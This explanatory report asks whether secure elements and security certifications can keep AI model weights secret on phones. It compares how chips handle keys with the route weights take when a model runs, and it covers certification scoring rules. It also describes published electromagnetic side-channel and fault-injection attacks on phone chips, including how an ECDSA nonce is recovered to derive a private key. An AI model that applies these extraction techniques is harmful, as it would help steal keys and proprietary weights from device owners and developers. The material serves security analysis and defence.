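# Can certified secure elements protect AI model weights on phones and other consumer devices?

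## Keys, model weights and the chips inside a phone

A secure element is a small chip, or an isolated part of a larger one, built to keep cryptographic keys secret even from someone who holds the device. Bank cards contain one, and so do many phones, where it protects payment credentials, identity documents and other keys. Independent laboratories attack these chips, and certification bodies certify those that withstand the attacks. Phones now also hold a much larger secret, the weights of AI models, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Can the chips and certificates that protect keys also protect weights?

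Companies have begun to run AI models on hardware they do not control. A model on a phone works without a network connection, responds faster and keeps personal data on the device, but the company has to hand over a copy, whereas a model in a data centre stays on the company's premises and only its answers go out. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone-based AI and defences against them, describes models on phones as lying outside the boundary that the developer controls. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype meant to protect language models on phones by reducing the risk that a proprietary model leaks to its end users.

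A stolen copy is useful because most of the cost of a model comes from making it. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on how AI companies can secure their weights cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. To use the weights, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers). A phone's owner already has both, because the phone can run the model and the model file normally describes the architecture.

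RAND's study concerns the most capable models, which take up terabytes. RAND counts their size as an advantage for the defender, because a company can notice terabytes leaving its network. A phone model, by contrast, is a file of a few gigabytes that the company itself has sent out. Some of these files don't need protection. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and RAND points out that securing one copy of a published model achieves nothing. The problem concerns models that their makers want to keep private, such as the ones Apple builds into its phones.

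### How a chip uses a key without releasing it

A cryptographic key is a number, often 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Anyone who has it can decrypt the files or produce the signatures that depend on it. No computer can find a 256-bit key by guessing, because there are 2^256 possibilities.

Suppose a bank wants to confirm that a payment request comes from a customer's phone. The phone's secure element holds a private key *k*, and the bank holds the matching public key *p*. The bank sends a fresh random message *m*. The chip returns a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*), which the bank checks against *m* and *p*. The check succeeds only if the signer had *k*, but there is no practical way to work out *k* from *s* and *p*. The chip therefore needs a command that signs messages but no command that outputs the key. Hardware security modules (HSMs), larger tamper-resistant devices that companies keep mostly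 in data centres, work on the same principle.

### Why running a model means reading its weights

A model seems to fit the same pattern, because a user who sends in a question needs the answer but not the weights. RAND likewise points out that most uses of a model do not require free read access to its weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that resists copying.

Running a model requires reading far more secret data than using a key. To sign a message, a chip reads a key of a few dozen bytes once. A neural network is made of layers, each of which mainly multiplies a list of input numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*, giving *y* = *Wx*. The multiplication uses every entry in the table, so the hardware has to fetch them all. Llama-3-8B, one of the language models that Wang and colleagues ran, has about 8 billion weights and occupies 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which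 is 250 million times the size of a 32-byte key. An ordinary "dense" language model like this one also writes its answer one token at a time, and the phone has to read nearly all the weights again for each new token.

### The parts of a phone and what passes through them

Most of the computing in a phone happens on one chip, the system on chip (SoC). It contains the general-purpose processors that run the operating system and apps, a graphics processor, and usually a neural processing unit (NPU), which does a neural network's multiplications quickly. Working memory holds what these processors are using, and flash storage keeps files when the power is off. Both are normally on chips separate from the SoC.

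Phones have two kinds of protected environment for secrets, and the difference between them matters a great deal for model weights. One is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode of the main processor. In *TEE Use Cases Today and Tomorrow*, Hayton (2026) explains that a modern operating system is large and hard to secure, so designers move the security-critical code into a much smaller system that runs outside it. Hayton works for Trustonic, a TEE supplier, and sits on the board of GlobalPlatform, the industry body that writes TEE standards. On phones with Arm processors, the TEE usually relies on TrustZone, a hardware feature that divides the system-on-chip (SoC) into an ordinary and a secure "world" and blocks software in the ordinary world from reading the secure world's memory. The two worlds still share the same silicon. In *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel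 Attacks on Mobile Devices*, Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues (2021) note that TrustZone mainly addresses software attacks and that physical attacks are outside its scope.

A secure element has its own processor, memory and defences against physical attack. Google's Titan M, a separate chip in Pixel phones, is one example. Apple's Secure Enclave does a similar job as an isolated subsystem within the SoC.

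An Android phone can sign a message without revealing much about the key outside its secure hardware. In the process Android's documentation describes, a banking app asks for a signature, and code inside the app forwards the request to a system service called Keystore. Keystore holds the app's key only as an encrypted package, a "key blob", which it can neither read nor use. It passes the blob and the message through a standard interface, KeyMint, to secure hardware. This hardware may be the TEE or, if the phone has one and the app requests it, a secure element that meets Android's StrongBox specification.

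Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) describes how a StrongBox chip signs with a stored key. The phone keeps each key as an encrypted blob in its ordinary file system, because the chip has memory for only a limited number of credentials. To decrypt the blob, the chip derives a wrapping key from a master key in its hardware and from data about the app. It decrypts the blob into an isolated slot of its own memory, checks any conditions attached to the key (a recent fingerprint match, for example), computes the signature and erases the readable key. The readable key exists only inside the chip and only during this task.

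A request to a language model takes another route:

1. The app turns the user's question into tokens.
2. Runtime software finds the model file in flash storage and copies the weights into working memory. If the developer encrypted the file, the software decrypts it at this stage.
3. The runtime hands the multiplications to the main processor, the graphics processor or the NPU.
4. The chosen processor fetches the weights from working memory layer by layer, and intermediate results go back to the same memory.
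5. The model produces a token, and the arithmetic starts again for the next one.

At most, the secure element supplies a decryption key in the second step. From then on, gigabytes of readable weights sit in working memory while the model runs, and longer if the phone keeps them loaded to save time. Wang and colleagues say this is why encrypting the model file is not enough.

### Side-channel attacks

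A side-channel attack recovers a secret from the physical by-products of a computation. A chip's power use and electromagnetic signals vary slightly with the data it is processing. One measurement usually reveals little, but over many runs with the same key, the random noise averages out and the part that depends on the key remains. An attacker can then infer the key even though the chip never outputs it. The time an operation takes can also reveal secrets, and software alone can sometimes measure it. Shepherd and colleagues observe that clean measurements are harder to obtain from a phone's SoC than from a simple chip, because the SoC is fast and has many cores running many tasks at once. That difficulty is incidental, whereas engineers deliberately build countermeasures into secure elements.

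### Fault injection

Fault injection means disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake an attacker can exploit. The attacker may briefly change the supply voltage or clock signal, heat the chip, or expose it to an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. The resulting error can make a processor skip an instruction. If that instruction checks whether software has a valid signature, the device may then run unauthorised code. Errors can also expose keys directly, because for some ciphers an attacker can learn about the key by comparing a correct result with a faulty one. According to Shepherd and colleagues, laboratories routinely use both fault injection and side-channel attacks when they evaluate smart cards and secure elements under Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluations.

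### Three attackers

How much protection a secret needs depends on who is trying to get it. The most common threat is malicious software, which arrives through an app or a remote exploit. If it takes over the operating system, it can read ordinary files and working memory, including any unprotected model. TEEs are designed to stop such software. An owner who unlocks the phone's software with tools from the internet gains much the same access. Shepherd and colleagues report that GlobalPlatform's security profile for TEEs covers both cases by including a remote attacker and an "on-device attacker" who may be a layman and needs no special equipment.

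Much of phone security, from file encryption to limits on PIN guesses, protects the owner's money and data from a thief who has the phone but lacks the PIN and the fingerprint. Such a thief hardly matters for model weights, because the same model runs on every phone of the same type, and anyone who wants it can buy a phone and unlock it lawfully.

The third attacker is that buyer, equipped with a laboratory. As the phone's owner, this attacker passes every fingerprint check, can run the model as often as needed, and can open the case, attach instruments and ruin several phones along the way. The attacker could be a hobbyist, a competitor or a government agency. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on a running model practical when attackers use their own instrumented devices, and much harder when the target is another person's phone. Makers of smart cards and secure elements plan for attackers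 with high-end oscilloscopes, chemical workbenches and electromagnetic pulse equipment. The minimum requirements for a GlobalPlatform TEE do not include protection against attackers this well equipped, although individual products may exceed them.

This attacker also gains far more by extracting weights than by extracting a typical key. A payment key taken from one phone gives access to one account, and the bank can cancel the key. Weights are identical on every device, so extracting them from one device exposes the weights used on all of them, and the developer cannot recall them.

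### Three forms of the proposal

People who suggest protecting weights "the way we protect keys" may mean any of three designs, which differ in where the weights become readable.

| Form | Where the weights are stored | Where the model runs | Where readable weights exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inside the secure element | Inside the secure element | Only inside the secure element |
| B | Encrypted in flash storage, with the key in the secure element | On the main processor or NPU | In working memory and in the processor that runs the model |
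| C | Encrypted in flash storage | On a hardened processor or NPU | Only within a hardened and certified path from storage to accelerator |

Form A is the most literal version. RAND recommended starting work on hardware that would secure weights while providing an interface for running the model, "analogous to hardware security modules in the cryptographic domain". A participant in an online forum described a similar device, an HSM for machine learning that would hold the weights in its own permanent memory, run the model, and have no function for exporting the weights. The participant added that such hardware could run closed models on a user's premises if it were resistant enough to physical attack, a situation close to that of a phone. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk also made the comparison with HSMs and said that nothing equivalent existed for weights.

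*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), official guidance that the US NSA issued with partners in five countries, lists an HSM among the places where an organisation might store weights. This is a weaker variant of form A because it covers only storage. If the HSM cannot also run the model, the weights have to leave it whenever somebody queries the model.

The same guidance recommends form B more plainly, advising organisations to encrypt the weights and keep the encryption keys in an HSM. It addresses organisations that run AI systems on their own premises or in private clouds, where the hardware's owner is the one protecting the weights. For devices in other people's hands, Trusted Computing Group's *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing* describes a product that keeps an AI application encrypted in flash and locked to one device until trusted software in a secure enclave verifies,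 decrypts and loads it. On phones, the idea goes back at least to the *AI Mobile Device Requirements Specification* (2021), a non-binding document from GSMA, the mobile operators' association. It asks for safeguards on AI models and requires phones to encrypt AI-related data with keys held in a secured environment such as a TEE.

Form B resembles how a StrongBox chip handles key blobs, since both use a small chip to protect more material than it can store. But a StrongBox chip decrypts a key blob and uses the key internally, while a model has to go to a processor large and fast enough to run it. A certified secure element can therefore keep the weights unreadable while the phone is off or the model is idle. Once the model starts, their secrecy depends on the SoC and the working memory.

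Form C tries to close that gap by extending the protection to every component that handles the weights. Hayton, writing for GlobalPlatform in *Secure Isolation Platforms*, identifies protecting the intellectual property in language models on user devices as a new task for isolation technology. Hayton says that the memory and speed these models require may force changes to present techniques, and sees an emerging need to isolate work inside AI and graphics processors. This work is more advanced in data centres. Anthropic has set out principles for extending a trusted environment to AI accelerators, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) designs whole buildings around protecting weights, but a data centre's operator also controls physical access.

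Wang and colleagues have partly achieved form C on phones. Their prototype keeps the weights in TrustZone-protected memory and lets the secure world use the NPU. Its threat model includes an attacker who controls the operating system but excludes side channels and physical attacks on memory, which TrustZone does not encrypt. The prototype therefore isolates the weights from other software but does not protect them from an owner with laboratory equipment. Full form C would need both protections, and its certificate would have to cover the memory, the NPU and the software that drives them, which is far more than the small chips that laboratories evaluate as secure elements.

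## What the certificates for secure chips test and what they leave out

A Common Criteria certificate confirms specific claims about one version of a product. The developer writes down what the product protects and against which attackers, and an independent laboratory tests whether the product meets those claims. Because the standard does not set how secure a phone chip has to be, equally impressive certificates may cover very different claims, only some of which help to keep model weights secret.

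### From security target to certificate

Google's Titan M2, the security chip in recent Pixel phones, went through the usual sequence:

1. An industry group or public agency writes a protection profile, which is a template of threats and requirements for one type of product. Makers of security chips generally use a profile called PP-0084.
2. The developer writes a security target, which applies the template to its own product. Google's *Titan H1D3 Secure Microcontroller with Crypto Library v1.5.2 Security Target Lite* (2025) is the public version of this document for Titan M2, and it adopts every threat in PP-0084.
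3. The security target defines the target of evaluation, meaning the exact hardware, software and documents under test. For Titan M2 these are the chip, the start-up code in its read-only memory, one version of a cryptographic library and the manuals.
4. A laboratory studies the design and attacks samples of the product. TÜV Rheinland Nederland, which has certified products under the Dutch scheme that Google used, describes the laboratories as commercial facilities that need a licence and accreditation under the general standard for testing laboratories, ISO 17025.
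5. A certification body oversees the laboratory, decides whether the product passes and publishes a report with the certificate, as TrustCB (2025) did for Titan M2 in June 2025.

The product is certified only as meeting the requirements in its security target. TÜV Rheinland Nederland advises buyers to read that document for its assumptions and the product's intended environment. The assumptions can matter a lot. One assumption in Titan M2's security target, for instance, is that the software Google later loads onto the chip will treat secret data properly.

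Certificates expire because attacks improve while the chip stays the same. *Comparing certificates*, part of the public sec-certs database, shows a 2023 German certificate, valid until July 2028, for an Infineon smartcard chip. To keep a product certified, the developer asks for a new assessment, in which the laboratory considers the attacks known by then. The developer may also return to the laboratory because the product has changed. Google's list of Pixel certifications gives Titan M2 one certificate number for phones on Android 13, another for Android 14 and 15, and a third for Android 16.

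### Why an EAL number says little about physical attacks

The figure companies quote most often is the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. Each level is a package of checks on the design documents, the development process, and the product's functions and weaknesses. A higher level means the laboratory examined the developer's claims more thoroughly, whatever those claims were. An operating system for ordinary servers can earn EAL4 without anyone measuring the power use of the machine it runs on, because its security target includes no claim of resistance to physical attacks.

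Titan M2 is also an EAL4 product. Its certified resistance to laboratory attacks comes from requirements added to that level, above all AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade of vulnerability analysis. EAL4 alone requires only AVA_VAN.3, which covers attackers with "enhanced-basic" attack potential. AVA_VAN.5 requires the product to withstand attackers with high potential, who may have months to work, expert skills and costly equipment.

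Even AVA_VAN.5 applies only to the threats listed in the security target. Titan M2's target includes physical probing and leakage, so the laboratory has to attack the silicon. If a target covers only software, the same grade may show only that very capable attackers failed to break the software. An EAL number doesn't include the AVA_VAN grade or the list of threats, so readers of a certificate need to look up both.

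Buyers can make a similar mistake with EUCC, the EU's newer scheme for Common Criteria certificates. It sorts certificates into "substantial" and "high", and "high" covers everything from AVA_VAN.3 upward. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists an NXP chip platform that earned "high" in August 2025, but a buyer can't tell from that label alone whether the platform reached AVA_VAN.5.

### How laboratories score an attack

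Laboratories use a points system to rate attack potential for smartcards and similar chips. The rules for EUCC are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It builds on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which draws on the experience of the smartcard industry and its evaluators. The points below come from ENISA's February 2025 draft, but the document's web page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now lists a final text from December 2025.

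The laboratory rates an attack on six factors:

- **Time.** An attack that takes less than an hour scores nothing, and one that takes more than a month scores 5 points for finding it and 8 for exploiting it.
- **Expertise.** The scale runs from laymen through proficient attackers, who can follow a detailed procedure, to experts, who can invent or adapt one. An attack may also need experts in several fields.
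- **Knowledge of the product.** Public information scores nothing. Documents that only a few of the developer's employees can see score up to 9 points.
- **Access to samples.** The rating depends on how many copies of the chip the attacker uses up or measures.
- **Equipment.** ENISA grades tools mainly by price. Those that cost up to €10,000 are "standard", those up to €200,000 "specialized", and dearer ones "bespoke".
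- **Special samples.** Developers can lend laboratories chips that run test software or contain known secrets. The attack scores extra points if a real attacker would have to obtain such samples too.

Every factor except the last has one score for finding the attack and another for exploiting it. Finding an attack ("identification" in ENISA's terms) covers all the work up to a convincing demonstration and a script that explains each step. Exploiting it means repeating it on another copy of the product. The method assumes that a different attacker does this with the script in hand, much as a stranger might after someone publishes an attack on the internet. The laboratory adds the two scores and looks up the sum:

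| Attackers whom the chip resists | Lowest total that qualifies |
|---|---|
| High potential | 31 points |
| Moderate potential | 25 points |
| Enhanced-basic potential | 21 points |
| Basic potential | 16 points |

A total below 16 earns no rating, and AVA_VAN.5 requires the top row. The chip fails if the laboratory finds a workable attack that scores 30 points, but an attack that scores 31 does not prevent certification. A certified chip may therefore have weaknesses that its laboratory knows about but considers hard enough to exploit.

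Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory extracts a key from a secure element, and that each copy of the chip holds a different key. The work might score as follows:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it on another chip | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | One week to one month | 6 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive internal documents | 4 | Nothing beyond the script | 0 |
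| Samples | 10 to 29 chips | 1 | Fewer than 10 chips | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Special samples | Not needed | 0 | Not applicable | – |
| Total | | 18 | | 14 |

The sum is 32, one point above the threshold, and the chip passes.

If every copy of the chip holds the same secret, the score falls from 32 to 18. ENISA's rules award no exploitation points when the attacker has already extracted a master key common to all copies of the product, because the script can include the key, so the second half of the table no longer counts. The laboratory has done the same work, but the chip now resists only attackers with basic potential and falls well short of AVA_VAN.5.

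ENISA's rule is about keys, but the same reasoning applies to model weights, which are also identical on every phone. Encrypting the model file with a different key for each phone would not help, because decryption always yields the same weights. A laboratory rating an attack on such a device-specific key would still award the exploitation points, as long as the security target defines the key as the asset to protect. A secure element can therefore meet AVA_VAN.5 for keys and still provide less than that level of protection for a model encrypted with one of them.

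The rules on time also distinguish between shared and individual secrets. In ENISA's example, an operator cancels a card's keys within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. An attack on a system-wide key may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. ENISA suggests a general limit of three to five years for shared keys, which is roughly how often card issuers replace a generation of cards. Developers may replace an AI model on phones sooner than that. If the old weights lose their value quickly, a slow attack is less worthwhile, but a developer would have to argue this for each model.

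Requiring many sample devices for an attack is unlikely to protect a mass-market phone. For a product made in *n* copies, ENISA considers finding an attack impractical once it needs 2,000 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. With 20,000 copies the limit is 1,025, and for a phone chip made in the millions it is 2,000. Even needing more than 100 samples adds only 3 points for the difficulty of finding the attack.

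ENISA expects laboratories to spend about three person-months on AVA_VAN.5 testing of a new chip, and one to three on a product built on a chip that already has a certificate. Evaluators are unlikely to attack a chip for longer than three months, so they estimate how long an unfinished attack would have taken. They have an advantage over outsiders because the developer gives them design information and, where needed, special samples. However, a government or a competitor that wants a valuable model could spend far more than three person-months on one chip.

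Scores can also fall after certification. Developing a new kind of attack earns points for time and expertise, but only until the certification bodies decide the technique has matured. After that, the same attack on the same chip earns fewer points. ENISA also expects to revise the ratings as computing power grows and tools become cheaper. A chip that passed with 32 points has little margin for either change, so a certificate's date matters as well as its grade.

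### How the other schemes treat physical attacks

Common Criteria is one of several schemes that a phone maker might cite. HSMs are usually validated under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. The US standards agency NIST also runs a narrower programme that tests only whether a product implements its encryption algorithms correctly. Google's list for Pixel phones on Android 16 includes an algorithm validation for Trusty, the phones' TEE. The validation shows that Trusty computes the algorithms correctly, but it is no evidence that Trusty can keep a secret from an attacker.

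SESIP, a scheme for connected devices, adapts Common Criteria so that makers can reuse evaluations of individual components. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance* describes five SESIP levels, from self-assessment to rigorous evaluation at Levels 4 and 5. PSA Certified, which the chip designer Arm helped to found, focuses on a chip's root of trust, the small part on which the security of the rest depends. Its Level 3 profile (PSA Certified, 2022) uses SESIP's terms and lists "Physical Attacker Resistance" separately from the requirements on software isolation. Another profile (PSA Certified, 2022) includes an option called "L2+SE", which combines a Level 2 chip with a secure element.

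GlobalPlatform certifies TEEs against its own protection profile. Laboratories that it accredits do the tests (GlobalPlatform, 2018). The certificate can cover a TEE in a finished device, a TEE on a chip, or only the hardware or software part. GlobalPlatform's *Certificate of Security Evaluation* (2024) for Xuantie TEE, a product of the chip company T-Head, covers a TEE on a chip but not a TEE in a finished device.

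| Scheme | What it covers | Who tests | Side channels and fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria under EUCC | Almost any IT product, with special rules for smartcards and similar chips | Accredited laboratories, overseen by a certification body | Laboratories must consider both for smartcard-type chips; AVA_VAN.5 requires at least 31 points |
| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptographic modules, including HSMs | Accredited laboratories; NIST and its Canadian counterpart validate the results | Physical requirements rise over four levels, and the highest requires protection against induced faults; NIST introduced the standard without approved pass-or-fail tests for side channels |
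| SESIP | Components and platforms for connected devices | The developer at Level 1, laboratories at higher levels | Depends on whether the security target claims resistance to physical attackers |
| PSA Certified | A chip's root of trust | Laboratories above Level 1 | Level 3 requires resistance to physical attackers |
| GlobalPlatform TEE | A TEE on a device or chip, or part of one | Laboratories accredited by GlobalPlatform | The basic profile concentrates on attacks that spread through software |

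The levels in different rows are not comparable, because a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 module, a PSA Level 3 chip and a SESIP Level 3 component have passed different evaluations. Even AVA_VAN.5, which SESIP shares with Common Criteria, does not always require 31 points on the table above, because ENISA wrote that table for smartcards and similar devices, to replace the one in the general Common Criteria method.

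### Three phone certificates compared

**Titan M2.** Of the three products compared here, this chip has the certificate that deals most directly with an attacker who holds the device. Its security target names seven threats:

- malfunctions caused by environmental stress
- abuse of the chip's functions
- physical probing
- physical manipulation
- leakage during normal operation
- leakage that an attacker provokes
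- weak random numbers

The tests cover both side-channel attacks and fault injection. The evaluation also covers production. The security target lists the sites where Google designs the chip and where its suppliers manufacture, package and test it, and ranks the physical design data and photomasks among the most closely guarded items.

The evaluation covers less than the phrase "certified chip" suggests. Google's security target excludes the embedded software, meaning the programs that run on top of the chip's cryptographic library. In a phone, this software includes the code that receives signing requests and decides whether to allow them. The certificate shows that the chip gives such code a well-protected place to run, but its developers are responsible for the security of the code itself.

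sec-certs records a Dutch certificate for version 5.8 of Qualcomm's TEE on the Snapdragon 865, a phone SoC. The laboratory Riscure evaluated it at EAL2 with an extra component, AVA_TEE.2, which GlobalPlatform wrote for TEEs. When GlobalPlatform announced its protection profile in 2015, it said it chose EAL2 with additions to concentrate on weaknesses that attackers could exploit widely through software. That aim is sensible for a system that must stop malicious apps on millions of phones, but the evaluation is not equivalent to the test Titan M2 passed, in which experts attack a single chip with expensive instruments.

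The target of evaluation in this case is one version of the TEE on one SoC. Wang and colleagues built a TrustZone prototype for language models that gave the secure world access to the NPU, which adds to the code and hardware that must be trusted. If Qualcomm made a similar change to its TEE, the old certificate would not cover the new version.

Android's pKVM is a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that divides a phone's memory among virtual machines. A sensitive program can run in a protected virtual machine, and pKVM prevents Android from reading that machine's memory even if an attacker has taken over Android. Attackers also have fewer places to look for errors in pKVM than in the Linux kernel. The Android Open Source Project's *Security* puts the core of pKVM at roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for the kernel.

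TrustCB's *SESIP Certificates* shows that pKVM version 14-6.1 received a Level 5 certificate on 30 July 2025. Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5, and Google's August announcement, *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*, describes a product that resists skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. No other product on TrustCB's list has a stated level as high. The nearest is NXP's SE050, a secure element built to withstand physical attacks, which has Level 4. This ranking makes sense only as a measure of how deeply each product was examined, and it would be badly misleading as a measure of how well each resists an attacker with a laboratory.

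DEKRA, the laboratory that evaluated pKVM, reports in *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) that the process "comprised software only", so it did not test the phone chips on which pKVM runs. It analysed the kernel-level code and built special tools for the job. Neither DEKRA's announcement nor Google's mentions physical attacks or quotes the security target, the document that would show whether such attacks were in scope. It is unconfirmed, for example, whether DEKRA considered an attacker who uses a fault to make the hypervisor skip a check. Because the evaluation covered only software, the certificate probably offers little assurance against these attacks.

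pKVM's protection depends on the chip it runs on. Other components of an SoC can read memory directly, without going through the main processor, so pKVM has to control them as well. The Android Open Source Project therefore sets requirements for SoC makers and warns that pKVM cannot provide confidentiality if they fail to meet them. Two phones could run the certified version of pKVM and protect a model unequally because their chips differ.

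Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* that Android's virtualization framework, which includes pKVM, is not a TEE, although it serves a similar purpose. On recent Arm processors with the necessary hardware, encryption of working memory is mandatory for the secure parts of the system but optional for the part where Android and its protected virtual machines run. Phone makers may leave it off there because it slows memory access, uses power and can cause problems with other components. Without it, someone who taps the connection between the processor and the memory chips could read the contents. Switching it on would prevent this but would not separate Android from a protected virtual machine if the hypervisor failed, because both use the same encryption key.

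Kuhne and colleagues propose a design that moves the protected virtual machines into a more strongly isolated part of the processor and encrypts each with its own key. Their threat model includes attackers who tap or freeze memory but excludes side channels. They did not have access to Arm hardware with the features they needed, so they tested the design on a simulator and an older board.

Google wrote that pKVM's certificate prepares Android for AI that works on "ultra-personalized data, with the highest assurances of privacy and integrity". In that situation, pKVM protects the phone's owner from a malicious app. DEKRA mentions local AI models among the workloads that pKVM can isolate, which could include hiding the weights from other software. But a developer may want to hide the weights from the owner, who can unlock the phone and replace its system software, including pKVM. The Android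 Open Source Project does not expect an unlocked phone to uphold pKVM's guarantees.

Unlocking a phone wipes its user data and invalidates the data that belonged to protected virtual machines. The phone's hardware can also prove its state to a remote server, so a developer could refuse to send a model to an unlocked phone. That would stop owners who rely on the official unlocking procedure, but not an owner who leaves the software alone and attaches instruments to the memory.

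### Coverage, scope and assurance gaps

Certificates can fail to protect a secret for three reasons, and each has its own remedy.

A device has a coverage gap when it has no suitable certified component. Some phones lack a certified secure element, which is also a problem for the EU's digital identity wallet. TEEs are more common, but Google says that many of them have no formal certificate or only one at a lower level. For various security functions, it plans to require Android manufacturers to use isolation technology that meets the same standard as pKVM. Such a rule can close a coverage gap as people replace their phones.

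The main difficulty for weights is the scope gap, where a device has a valid certificate that excludes the part or the attack that matters. In form B, a secure element guards the key to an encrypted model file. Titan M2's certificate would cover that key while it is inside the chip, but not the memory and the NPU that handle the decrypted weights. A pKVM certificate might cover the software that isolates those weights, but not the chip or, as far as the public statements show, physical attacks. Holding both certificates would not close the gap, because neither covers an attacker who measures the memory or the NPU while the model runs.

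Even when a certificate covers the right component and the right attack, the evaluation can miss a flaw. In a well-known case, the EUCLEAK side-channel attack recovered keys from certified Infineon chips. Extending a certificate to more components does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because the laboratory then has more to examine in the same few months.

Recent EU guidance shows how certification might extend further into a phone's main chip. ENISA's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards and similar devices* (2026) applies smartcard-style evaluation to secure subsystems inside an SoC, which have physical protection like a smartcard's but share the chip with other components. Under the guidance, the developer therefore explains how the host chip meets the subsystem's integration requirements, and evaluators have to consider whether their results still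 apply when a manufacturer puts the same subsystem into another chip. The functions ENISA describes are cryptographic operations, random number generation and the arithmetic that supports cryptography. An NPU that multiplies gigabytes of weights would be a much larger object to evaluate, but the guidance is a starting point for form C.

None of these certificates appears to treat model weights as a separate asset. Titan M2's security target lists three assets: user data, the embedded software and the chip's security services. The pKVM announcements mention running AI models in isolation but do not identify weights as an asset that DEKRA tested. Other published profiles may differ, and Common Criteria allows a developer to name weights as an asset. The omission hardly matters for a secure element, since "user data" can include a piece of a model stored on the chip.

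For an SoC, the wording of the security target would matter more. For form C, it would have to list the decrypted weights as an asset, include the phone's owner among the attackers, and cover the memory, the NPU and the connections between them. It would also have to treat the weights as a secret common to all devices. Under ENISA's rule, finding the attack would then have to score 31 points by itself, with no points added for repeating it, whereas the invented attack above scored 18.

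## Laboratory attacks on ordinary phone processors

The certificates for Qualcomm's TEE and for pKVM give little assurance against someone who attaches instruments to a phone's main chip. In December 2025, two research teams published results of such attacks on chips used in mid-range Android phones. One team measured electromagnetic signals and recovered most of a secret number that software uses to make a digital signature. The other used fault injection and gained complete control of a phone chip, typically within minutes. Neither team attacked an AI model, but phones run models on the same main chips and may also keep the models' encryption keys there.

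### Earlier attacks on phones

Researchers have attacked phones in the laboratory for more than fifteen years. Shepherd and colleagues surveyed over 50 papers, published between 2009 and 2021, on fault injection and side channels in mobile devices. Most of the phones studied had much simpler chips than today's. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (Oberhansl, Schink and colleagues, 2025) lists side-channel studies of cryptography on phones released from 2010 to 2018. One team extracted a device-specific key from the encryption hardware of an iPhone 4. Another recovered the key that encrypted the start-up firmware of an undisclosed device from 2012, which closely resembles the key for an encrypted model file.

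*Nonce@Once* (2021) is the direct forerunner of the new work. In it, Alam and colleagues used a sensor on the outside of the casing to recover signature secrets from two inexpensive phones. Researchers have also measured newer models, including the iPhone 14 Pro and the Pixel 9, but to learn what a phone was doing or displaying, not to recover its keys.

### Recovering signature secrets from a Fairphone

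Oberhansl and colleagues studied whether attacks like the 2021 one still work on a modern phone. Most work at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, and others at BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, which helped fund the study. They had reason to expect difficulties because recent phone chips keep changing the speed of their cores and move tasks between them.

The team began with a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer about as complex as the phones in the 2021 study. It then moved to the Fairphone 4, a 2021 phone whose Snapdragon 750G chip is also in the Samsung Galaxy A52 5G. That chip has eight cores of two designs.

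On both devices the target was ECDSA, a common method of making digital signatures. To sign a message, the software starts from a short number *z* computed from the message, the private key *d*, and a fresh random number *k* called the nonce. From *k* it computes a number *r*, and then

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *n* is a public constant. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone who learns the nonce can rearrange the equation to get the private key, *d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*, because every other number in it is public. The software uses each nonce only once, so an attacker cannot average out the noise over many runs and has to read the nonce from a single recording.

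The software processes the nonce one bit at a time, and each bit determines whether it swaps two sets of numbers. This step is designed to take the same time for a 0 and a 1, which defeats timing attacks. But the data being processed still differ between the two cases across many machine words at once, so a single secret bit has a comparatively large effect on the chip's emissions.

The team tested two open-source cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and libgcrypt. OpenSSL used a 521-bit nonce, and libgcrypt processed a 255-bit secret with a different type of curve.

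| Device | Software | Recordings analysed | Secret bits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | OpenSSL | 4 | 496, 508, 509 and 517 of 521 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | libgcrypt | 4 | 207, 210, 226 and 235 of 255 |
| Fairphone 4 with Linux | OpenSSL | 2 | 505 and 517 of 521 |
| Fairphone 4 with Android | OpenSSL in an app | 2 | 416 and 387 of 521 |

In the best recording from the Raspberry Pi, only four of the 521 bits were wrong, compared with about 260 for random guessing. Even an attacker who didn't know which four were wrong would have only about 3 billion candidates to check, which a computer can do.

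libgcrypt's developers had changed their code after the 2021 study to reduce the leak. The change made the attack harder, but Oberhansl and colleagues still consider an attack from a single recording feasible, with more computation. They also tested another countermeasure, which Alam and colleagues had proposed, and found that the emissions still depended strongly on the secret. OpenSSL's developers discussed a countermeasure but never adopted one. Both libraries exclude physical side channels from the attacks they promise to resist.

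For the first Fairphone test, the researchers replaced Android with a version of Linux that let them limit background activity and keep the calculation on one core. The phone's newer chip required more preparation, but after that the attack was no harder than on the Raspberry Pi and the results were as good.

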